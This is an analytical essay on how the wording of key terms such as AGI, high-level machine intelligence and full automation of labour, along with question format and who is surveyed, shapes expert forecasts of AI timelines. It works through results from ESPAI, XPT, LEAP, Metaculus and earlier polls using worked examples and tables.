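# How differing definitions of key terms distort expert surveys on advanced AI

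## What do these surveys ask, and how can a word change the result?

Expert surveys on advanced AI collect estimates of when AI will match or exceed human abilities and how likely it is to do severe harm. Most respondents are AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and experienced forecasters. Policymakers and journalists tend to quote the results as a single year or percentage, attached to a term such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "human-level AI" or "extinction".

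None of these terms has a settled meaning. AGI, for example, refers loosely to AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, so the people who write each survey supply their own definition, and respondents then have to interpret it. Survey researchers also worry about framing effects, where different ways of asking about the same event produce different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias (the people who answer differ from those who don't) and anchoring (a number the respondent has just seen pulls the answer towards it).

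### Who answers, and for what reward

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the questions have hardly changed between waves, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. For the 2023 wave, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered each researcher a $50 reward that did not depend on accuracy, and received 2,778 responses.

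The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which they forecast alone and in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-run questions that have since been resolved, on which superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

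Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members five or six questions roughly every month and will continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts across the first three waves, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The prizes are based on proper scoring rules, formulas that give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they really believe.

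Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast. Forecasters earn points and compete on leaderboards, and they now include bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from the site's summer 2026 tournament with a bot in first place. Metaculus's AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, under a definition with four conditions.

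### From answers to a headline number

When ESPAI asks when something will happen, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half are given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. The other half are given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probabilities.

Either way, the three pairs are points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each future year. The curve can never fall. Someone who answers 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070 has given three points, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them to fill in the rest. The year in which the fitted curve crosses 50% is that person's median, meaning they think the event is as likely to come before that year as after it.

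"Median" has another use, which is easy to mix up with this one. Line up everybody's answers from lowest to highest, and the median is the one in the middle. When LEAP's reports mention "the median expert", they mean this middle answer. ESPAI's headline years come from a different calculation. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that the event has happened by year *t*, and there are *n* respondents, the team averages the curves,

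*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*,

and reports the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches one half. This has a practical advantage over averaging the years themselves. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", and the team entered 100,000,000 years for them. In an ordinary average a single such answer would swamp the rest, whereas here it only keeps one person's curve near zero.

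Questions about harm more often call for a single probability. In spring 2026, for instance, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert's answer was 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

### Four sources of difference

Two answers to what looks like the same question can differ because the respondents hold different beliefs about the world, which is what a survey sets out to measure. But the organisers may also have given different definitions, the respondents may have read the same definition in different ways, or the question may have come in a different format. Readers can't tell from the published numbers alone which of these caused the difference.

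Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AI to do all desk work by 2032 and all physical work by 2045. A survey asks them when "AGI" will arrive but doesn't define the term. Ana thinks AGI only has to do intellectual work, so she answers 2032. Ben thinks it must also do physical work, such as fixing a boiler, so he answers 2045. The survey records a thirteen-year disagreement even though their forecasts are identical.

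Different readings of a word can also hide disagreement. Carla expects AI to take over desk work in 2040 and physical work in 2060, while Dev expects 2030 and 2040. If Carla reads the word as Ana does and Dev reads it as Ben does, both answer 2040.

| Respondent | AI does all desk work by | AI does all physical work by | Takes "AGI" to mean | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2032 | 2045 | all desk work | 2032 |
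| Ben | 2032 | 2045 | all work | 2045 |
| Carla | 2040 | 2060 | all desk work | 2040 |
| Dev | 2030 | 2040 | all work | 2040 |

Carla and Dev look like a consensus, yet they are ten years apart on desk work and twenty on physical work.

A large sample does not remove this problem. Suppose 101 respondents all share Ana's and Ben's beliefs, but 51 read the word as Ana does and 50 read it as Ben does. The median answer is 2032. If one person switches from Ana's reading to Ben's, the median becomes 2045. Real answers are more spread out, so the median would shift more gradually, but in the same direction. Asking for a probability doesn't help either, because Ana would put the chance of AGI by 2040 close to 100% and Ben would put it close to zero.

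With a printed definition, Ana and Ben would have agreed on a year, but which year would depend on the definition. Metaculus provides a real example because it has asked about both "weak" and "strong" AGI. Hadshar reports that on 31 October 2022, its forecasters gave even odds of weak AGI by 2028 and strong AGI by 2040. Both forecasts came from the same site on the same day, and probably from many of the same people, so the strong version's extra criteria presumably explain most of the twelve-year gap.

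People can read a question differently even when the survey defines its terms. Murphy and colleagues write detailed rules for settling each LEAP question and show them to the panel, but they still had to drop a question on AI use in school lessons because so many people had misunderstood it. Another LEAP question asked what share of the panel would later pick each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid), but the institute's report presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out the mismatch and argued that many respondents had probably misread the long question as well. The institute corrected its wording and maintained that the main findings stood. But the two readings can lead to very different answers. A panelist who is sure progress will be slow, but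 expects a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, should write 25% for "rapid" if the question is about the panel's choices and roughly zero if it is about the scenario's probability.

The format of a question can change the answers even when the definition and how people read it stay the same. In a follow-up survey that the XPT's organisers sent to participants after it closed, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", that is, by 2072. The two extra years hardly explain the difference. People seem to need less confidence to tick "agree" than to write down a probability of 50%. An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as an extreme case, found a much larger effect. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI, and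 those who had first seen example odds for rare events gave far lower figures. The answers under different ways of asking differed by a factor of almost a million.

Some effects of question format are simple arithmetic. In LEAP's eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the median answers were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who holds exactly those views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so their even-odds year is between the two, perhaps in the late 2050s. Reporting the result as "even odds of AGI by 2050" would be wrong because it leaves out the assumption.

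### Which comparisons isolate the wording

The best way to isolate the effect of a change in wording is to randomly assign each respondent one version of the question. The groups' beliefs then differ only by chance, so a gap in their answers too large to be explained by chance must come from the difference between the versions.

In the 2023 ESPAI, two groups of respondents saw the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One group was given fixed probabilities and filled in years, and its answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years ahead. The other was given fixed years and filled in probabilities, which moved the date to 2057, 34 years ahead. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the widely quoted result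 of 2047.

Wording does not always matter this much. The same team randomly gave some respondents a definition of "AI safety research" with an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, and found no significant change in how strongly people wanted society to prioritise such research. Random assignment also shows only the combined effect of all the differences between two versions. ESPAI also splits its respondents between HLMI and the automation of all occupations, and the forecast dates are about seventy years apart, but the two sets of questions differ in more than the key term.

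Asking the same people about different definitions gives weaker but still useful evidence. During the XPT, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060, meaning a single system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to "AGI", defined as AI cheap and able enough to substitute fully for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Hadshar finds the 2060 date among the superforecasters who answered the follow-up too, so the beliefs should be much the same. However, the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while it was under way. The release should, if anything, have made people expect AGI sooner, so the stricter definition is still the most likely reason for most of the drop.

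People most often compare separate surveys, but these comparisons can rarely isolate the effect of any one difference. Researchers surveyed by ESPAI in 2023 gave 2047 for HLMI, and LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047 for AGI in 2026. The two groups may well disagree despite giving the same year, because the definitions differ. LEAP's definition is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as human labour. But it also requires a product on the market and a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, whereas ESPAI asks only about feasibility. The respondents also differ, and two and a half years of AI progress separate the surveys.

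Forecasts that use different definitions can sometimes still be compared. Hadshar notes that the XPT's test for advanced AI was looser than Metaculus's strong AGI, because it contained only some of the same criteria. A system cannot meet all the criteria before it meets some of them, so the XPT superforecasters, whose median for the looser test was 2060, would have to give 2060 or later for the stricter one to be consistent. Metaculus's median for the stricter test was 2040 on the day the tournament closed. The differing definitions cannot explain this gap of at least twenty years, and if anything they make it look smaller. It must come from the forecasters' beliefs, how they read the criteria, or how each organiser collected and rewarded the forecasts, and the two medians alone do not show how much each contributed.

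## What have surveys meant by "human-level" AI and "AGI"?

Survey teams have been asking since 1972 when machines will match people, but hardly any two have asked about the same thing. Early polls referred to a level of intelligence, while later ones used increasingly long definitions based on the professions, tasks or jobs machines could do. Researchers' forecasts from before 2025 are outdated because they predate today's systems, but they still help to separate the effect of wording from other differences between surveys.

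### From "adult human level" to a share of jobs

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the earliest known poll. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level", which Michie did not define further. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The median was 50 years, or 2022, but AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who expected it to take 35 years may have chosen 50.

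Whether 2022 was a good forecast depends on what the phrase meant. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser interviewed researchers who disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it arrived with large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material than today's models need. Michie's respondents were roughly right by Agüera y Arcas's standard but too early by Bach's.

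*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) dealt with the lack of a definition by asking about milestones. It asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI when AI would pass the Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to pass for a human), solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science, and go beyond the human level. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for third grade, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child. Another expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test, because an AI posing as a human would have to hide its superior abilities.

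Even a milestone such as passing the Turing test can be ambiguous. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some participants asked which version of the test the question meant. The team told them to imagine a one-hour version, since chatbots might game a five-minute one.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, went back to a single definition but looked for a neutral alternative to "human-level intelligence", a term they found elusive and expected to put some people off. In 2012 and 2013 they asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date among their 170 respondents was 2040.

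One expert wrote back that they couldn't tell what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in. Suppose a country has 100 professions, and the ten largest employ 60% of its workers. A machine that mastered only those ten could do the jobs most workers have, but only 10 of the 100 professions.

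The first ESPAI, run in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), kept the name HLMI but raised the standard from most professions to every task, which unaided machines had to do better and more cheaply than people. The machine-learning researchers surveyed gave this a 50% chance of happening within 45 years, by 2061. Grace and colleagues wrote that previous surveys should, all else being equal, give earlier dates because their definitions were less demanding.

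A few months later, Walsh (2017) used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to survey three new groups in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The median forecast was 2061 among AI researchers, 2065 among robotics experts, and 2039 among readers of the news website The Conversation.

Two teams then replaced "most" and "every" with numbers. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, avoided terms such as AGI and HLMI. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks humans currently do for pay at least as well as a typical human. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed another group of researchers, most of them in 2019. They defined "human-level machine intelligence" as machines collectively being able to do over 90% of economically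 relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task", and the resulting forecast was 2060.

Definitions of AGI have since diverged further. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", regardless of its other abilities. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, defined it as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

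AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, contains a much vaguer result. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The sentence that gives this figure does not define AGI, so respondents may have been doubting different abilities, such as doing a plumber's job or producing original science.

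The phrase "current AI approaches" in that question is also open to interpretation. It covers more than language models, but The Decoder narrowed it to those in its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. It also refers to the methods of 2024 and early 2025, and respondents had to decide how much a method can change before it counts as a new one. The survey had 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% probably describes only part of the sample. We also can't infer from the answers when respondents expect AGI, since someone can expect it within ten years and also expect it to need a new method.

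The definitions differ in six main ways. In the table, "implied" means that the wording seems to require something without stating it, and each date is the year by which a group gave a 50% chance of AI meeting the definition.

| Survey | Share of work | Human yardstick | Physical work | Cost | Unaided | Feasible or in use | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | not stated | adult human | not stated | not stated | not stated | feasible | 2022 |
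| Goertzel and colleagues, 2009 | separate milestones | third-grader; human in conversation; Nobel-level scientist | not stated | not stated | not stated | feasible | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | most professions | typical human | not stated | not stated | not stated | feasible | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | every task | human workers | implied | cheaper | yes | feasible | 2061 |
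| Walsh, 2017 | most professions | typical human | not stated | not stated | not stated | feasible | 2061 (AI); 2065 (robotics); 2039 (public) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90%; 99% of paid tasks | typical human | implied | not stated | not stated | feasible | 2043; 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | median person paid for the task | implied | not stated | not stated | feasible | 2060 |
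| AAAI, 2025 | no definition with the result | – | – | – | – | – | no date |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | over 90% of roles | human workers | implied | cheaper | implied | feasible | 2033 |

### How each choice should move the date

The share of tasks required probably matters most, because a standard of "every task" isn't met until AI masters the hardest one. Suppose the economy consists of 100 tasks, and AI masters 90 of them by 2035, nine more by 2045, and the last one, perhaps calming a frightened toddler at the dentist, in 2090. AI then meets a 90% standard in 2035, a 99% standard in 2045, and an "every task" standard in 2090. If AI doesn't master the last task until 2150, only the "every task" date changes, moving back sixty years.

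Uncertainty about individual tasks adds to the effect. Say that ten hard tasks remain, and that AI has an 80% chance of mastering each one by 2050, independently of the others. The chance that it masters all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%,

while the chance that it masters at least nine of them is

0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 38%.

Real tasks are not independent, because one general advance could solve several at once. This dependence narrows the gap. In the extreme case where either all ten tasks are solved or none are, both chances are 80%.

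Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a pattern much like the one in the 100-task example. Their median respondent gave even odds of AI being able to do half of all paid tasks in 10 years, 90% of them in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. In this forecast, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%. The number of people who thought the standard would or might never be met also rose, from 5 for half of all tasks to 6 for 90% and 15 for 99%. Everyone answered the questions in ascending order, which may have encouraged them to spread out their dates, but it is hard to see why that alone would have doubled the forecast from 25 years to 50.

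The human standard that AI must meet can be ambiguous. A typical human can't remove an appendix or land an airliner, so "as well as a typical human", read literally, is a very low bar for a skilled profession. Most respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon or pilot. Zhang and colleagues removed the ambiguity by specifying the median person paid to do the task. All else equal, a higher standard should lead to later forecasts. In a 2016 survey that Walsh describes, Oren Etzioni asked 80 Fellows of the AAAI about "superintelligence", an intellect far beyond the best human brains in nearly every field. None expected it within ten years, and a quarter said never.

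But a definition can set a high standard for a narrow range of tasks, as the one Field used does. An AI could outdo the best scientists and still be unable to fix a boiler, so it might meet that definition before it met one that covers most professions. Respondents have to guess which definition is harder to meet.

None of the definitions mentions physical work, though several include it by implication. "Every task" covers it. Whether a 90% threshold includes it depends on how much of the work is physical. AI could meet that threshold without robots if 8% of roles needed a body, but not if 30% did. One of the Summit's respondents thought that more than 10% of roles were manual or needed a human-like body, giving construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers as examples. Another would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Somebody who expects robotics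 to lag far behind would make a much larger adjustment.

The cost condition should make forecasts later, because a machine may be able to do a job long before it can do it for less than a person's wage. The word "unaided" should also make them later, because it rules out a system that needs a human to check its work. None of these surveys varied either condition on its own, so the size of the effects is unknown.

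All the definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers use them. A definition based on use would lead to later dates, because firms take years to buy, install and trust new systems. The Summit's organisers told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. One respondent observed that many arguments for slower timelines are about how long capabilities take to spread. Those arguments would support a late date only if the definition required adoption.

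Two other details of the definition can change the forecast. The Summit's organisers and Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted only work that people do now, whereas "every task" could include jobs that don't exist yet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked separately about many specialised systems sharing the work and about a single, broadly capable system. For 90% of tasks, the median forecast was 25 years for the specialised systems and 32.5 years for the single one. For 99%, it was 50 years for both, perhaps because respondents thought that anything able to do nearly all tasks would have to be general.

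### How much of the spread comes from the definitions?

If respondents in every survey were as sensitive to wording as Gruetzemacher's, surveys with stricter definitions should report later dates. At first they seem to, with a median of 2040 for "most professions" in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2061 for "every task" in the first ESPAI.

Walsh's results undercut this explanation. His AI researchers saw the easier definition but also gave 2061. Grace and colleagues called his question "almost identical" to theirs and took the match as a sign that their findings were robust. But they had also described his definition as less demanding, which by their own reasoning should have produced an earlier date. Either his respondents were more cautious, which cancelled out the effect of the easier wording, or the difference in wording barely affected their answers.

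There is good evidence that forecasts depend on who is asked. Everyone in Walsh's survey got the same wording and format, yet the median dates ranged from 2039 for the public to 2065 for roboticists. Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom got early dates because so many of their respondents, 72 out of 170, came from AGI conferences. Their breakdown partly supports him, since the AGI group gave 2040 and the other three groups gave dates between 2048 and 2050. But even those three groups' dates were more than ten years earlier than those of Walsh's experts. Walsh also had everyone classify up to 70 occupations as automatable or not before giving a date, which may have reminded them how varied human work is.

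Other surveys show differences at least as large between groups given the same definition. In the first ESPAI, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at two mainstream AI conferences.

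There is also evidence that respondents sometimes overlook the wording of a definition. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the requirement from every task to over 90% of tasks and dropped the condition about cost, yet their date of 2060 was two years later than the 2058 they calculated from the 2016 data by the same method. Researchers may have become just pessimistic enough to hide the effect, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

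The 2060 figure is also 17 years later than the 2043 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues got for nearly the same share of tasks in a survey a year earlier. Question format may explain part of the gap. Gruetzemacher's respondents all answered fixed-probabilities questions, while Zhang's team gave half of theirs fixed years. In Zhang and colleagues' data, fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter. The later survey's stricter standard may explain some of the rest.

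People who see a single definition probably answer largely from a general idea of human-level AI, and attend to the exact threshold only when they see several definitions side by side. Results from the AGI conferences fit this. Attendees surveyed in 2009 gave 2040 as the date for passing a Turing test, and those surveyed in 2012 gave the same year for mastering most professions, although Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine able to master most professions could very likely pass a Turing test. But the earlier survey had only 21 respondents, so the match could easily be chance.

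The same question applies to current forecasts, such as the Summit's median of 2033. That is fourteen years earlier than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI. The Summit's answers were also much closer together, with the middle half between 2031 and 2036. One reader suggested that the range was narrower because the Summit asked about 90% of jobs instead of all tasks. Another replied that most of the difference came from who was surveyed. The ESPAI surveyed AI researchers at large, while the Summit surveyed people who work on AI risk, and people who think AGI is far away are less likely to choose that work.

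Gruetzemacher's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between the two surveys comes from their definitions. In those figures, going from 99% of tasks to 90% halved the wait. The Summit's organisers asked about jobs, in words very close to those of the ESPAI's question on the automation of all occupations. That question produced a date some seventy years later than the ESPAI's 2047, and halving the wait gives about 2070. The Summit's date was 2033, so on this comparison the respondents and the intervening progress in AI would have to account for nearly forty years. If the Summit's date is instead compared with the ESPAI's 2047, which was 24 years away at the time, halving the wait gives 2035, and the definition seems to explain nearly all of the gap.

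Progress since 2023 has probably led groups other than AI safety leaders to expect earlier dates too. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. However, "AGI-like" is looser than any definition in the table and could describe systems well short of the Summit's standard.

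## Why did researchers date the automation of all jobs decades after machines that can do every task?

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and even odds that they would be able to do every job by 2116. The organisers assigned the two questions at random, so the 69-year gap almost certainly comes from the questions themselves.

### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

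One group read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group read about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, it is possible to build unaided machines that do "the task" better than people and at lower cost. Both groups had instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

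A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating on them and talking to their families. If machines do every task better and more cheaply, there is nothing left for the surgeon to be better at. HLMI therefore seems to bring FAOL with it. The reverse need not hold, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) accordingly treats it as a matter of logic that HLMI can't come before FAOL. In terms of probabilities, for any year *t*,

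P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*),

since every future in which HLMI has arrived is also one in which FAOL has. The even-odds date for FAOL should be the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier.

Grace and colleagues are more cautious, and write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. HLMI could come before FAOL if a job is more than the sum of its tasks. Perhaps machines could do each part of a surgeon's work before any system could switch between the parts at the right times. But switching at the right times is arguably a task too, and it is hard to see why automating it should take another 69 years.

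### The size of the gap

The same pattern appeared in all three waves for which the team has published both dates.

| Wave | Question | Responses | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HLMI | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2016 | FAOL | 97 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | HLMI | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | FAOL | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | HLMI | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| 2023 | FAOL | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

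In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years and of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 122 years, a gap of 77 years. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 in the 2023 survey. Some later accounts give 2136 as the 2016 survey's FAOL date, but 2138 matches the 122 years in Grace and colleagues' original paper.

Relative to the length of the wait, the two groups disagreed about as much over the 10% dates as over the 50% dates, even though the 10% dates are only 10 to 21 years apart. In 2023, the wait for a 10% chance was 14 years for FAOL and 4 for HLMI, and the wait for a 50% chance was 93 years for FAOL and 24 for HLMI. FAOL was between three and four times as far away in both cases.

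The late FAOL dates also depend on curve fitting. Half of the FAOL respondents only gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them any date after 2073 comes from extending a curve beyond their last answer. The medians of the raw answers avoid this problem. AI Impacts published them for 2016, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published them for 2023.

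| Median answer | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 30% | 3% | 50% | 10% |

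The last row mixes two horizons because of a typing error in 2016, which the team repeated to keep later waves comparable. On these figures, the gap at 50% is 50 years in both waves, which is smaller than the published gap but still large. Among people asked for probabilities in 2016, the chances given for the two milestones within 20 years differed by a factor of a thousand.

Adamczewski also found that the fitted curves for the 2023 FAOL respondents formed two large clusters, with probabilities by 2080 or 2100 near zero in one and near certainty in the other. The HLMI curves were spread out too, but less sharply divided. The FAOL date of 2116 therefore combines the forecasts of people who expect full automation much sooner with those of people who expect it much later or never. Since random assignment should have put the same mix of opinions in both groups, the FAOL question itself probably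 caused some of the split. Perhaps some people read it much as others read the HLMI question, while the rest thought it was far more demanding.

### Did "task" and "job" mean different things?

"Task" can suggest something small and well specified, such as folding a shirt or translating a page. Jobs also include vaguer responsibilities, such as noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the plan. Someone who reads "task" narrowly could expect machines to do every task long before they can do every job.

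In 2023, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrow tasks listed in the survey, and gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the HLMI question is in the first of seven parts and the task list is in the fifth. The order in 2016 was similar. In those two waves, people who took "every task" to mean small tasks must have done so without being prompted by the list. They would also have read "task" differently from the survey team, whose definition of FAOL refers to an entire occupation as "the task".

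The dates for individual occupations don't fit well with the idea that respondents took tasks to be mental and jobs to be partly physical, so that FAOL had to wait for better robots. In 2016, the median respondent gave even odds of automating truck drivers in 10 years, retail salespeople in 13.5 and surgeons in 30, but AI researchers, who work at a desk, in 50.

Respondents also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. In 2023, the most answers (91) fell under computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts, entertainment, sport and media (39). Building and repair work wasn't in the top five, though some respondents may have named plumbers or electricians, so dexterity doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle they had in mind. Computing may have ranked first because AI researchers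 overrate the difficulty of their own work, or because they know more about what makes it hard.

In both 2016 and 2023, respondents expected machines to replace AI researchers later than they expected HLMI. Yet AI research consists of tasks that human workers do, so machines that could do every task could also do AI research. (In 2023, respondents also expected machines to solve a long-standing mathematical problem later than HLMI, but that is easier to defend because human workers may not be able to solve it either.) Respondents asked about HLMI probably never compared "every task" with the hardest work they knew. They may have answered from a general impression of human-level AI, as people in other surveys seem to have done.

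### Did respondents allow for disasters or slow adoption?

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents could allow for a war or collapse that halts research, which would lower their probabilities.

It is possible to work out how much disruption they would have had to expect. Suppose that a disruption rules out FAOL altogether, that its probability is *d*, and that FAOL is otherwise as likely as HLMI. In 2023, the median chances within 20 years were 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI, so

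0.02 = (1 − *d*) × 0.30,

which makes *d* about 93%. The 2016 figures of 0.01% and 10% would require a *d* of 99.9%. Medians don't combine this neatly, but researchers would need to be nearly certain of catastrophe for the missing instruction to explain the gap. They clearly weren't. In 2016, FAOL respondents who had read no such instruction gave truck driving a 75% chance of being automatable within 20 years and a 95% chance within 50. The instruction may account for a few years, but hardly for decades.

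Respondents may also have estimated when machines would replace workers, although the question asked when this would be feasible. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy with no workers left, and the original paper describes the question as emphasising the consequences for employment. A respondent who skimmed it could have estimated when the last workers would lose their jobs.

But FAOL respondents were told at the start to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and the 2022 questionnaire reminded them when it asked them to name one of the last occupations. If they ignored both instructions, they should have given late dates for every job, because replacing a country's truck drivers also takes time. The forecasts of 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 for shop staff seem too short for complete adoption. Respondents might have considered adoption only for jobs that law or custom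 protects, such as a judge's. That could explain part of the gap, although few such barriers protect the computing and science jobs they named most often.

### Did the earlier questions push the date back?

Some respondents were asked directly when HLMI would arrive. Others were asked about FAOL, but first they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and date that too.

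This sequence might have pushed the FAOL date back because people like their answers to look consistent. After giving one job 10 years and another 50, respondents may have felt that "all occupations" needed a much larger number. In the simplest version of this explanation, the dates would rise with each question, but the 2016 medians fell twice. They were 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 50 for AI researchers, 100 for the last occupation and 90 for FAOL.

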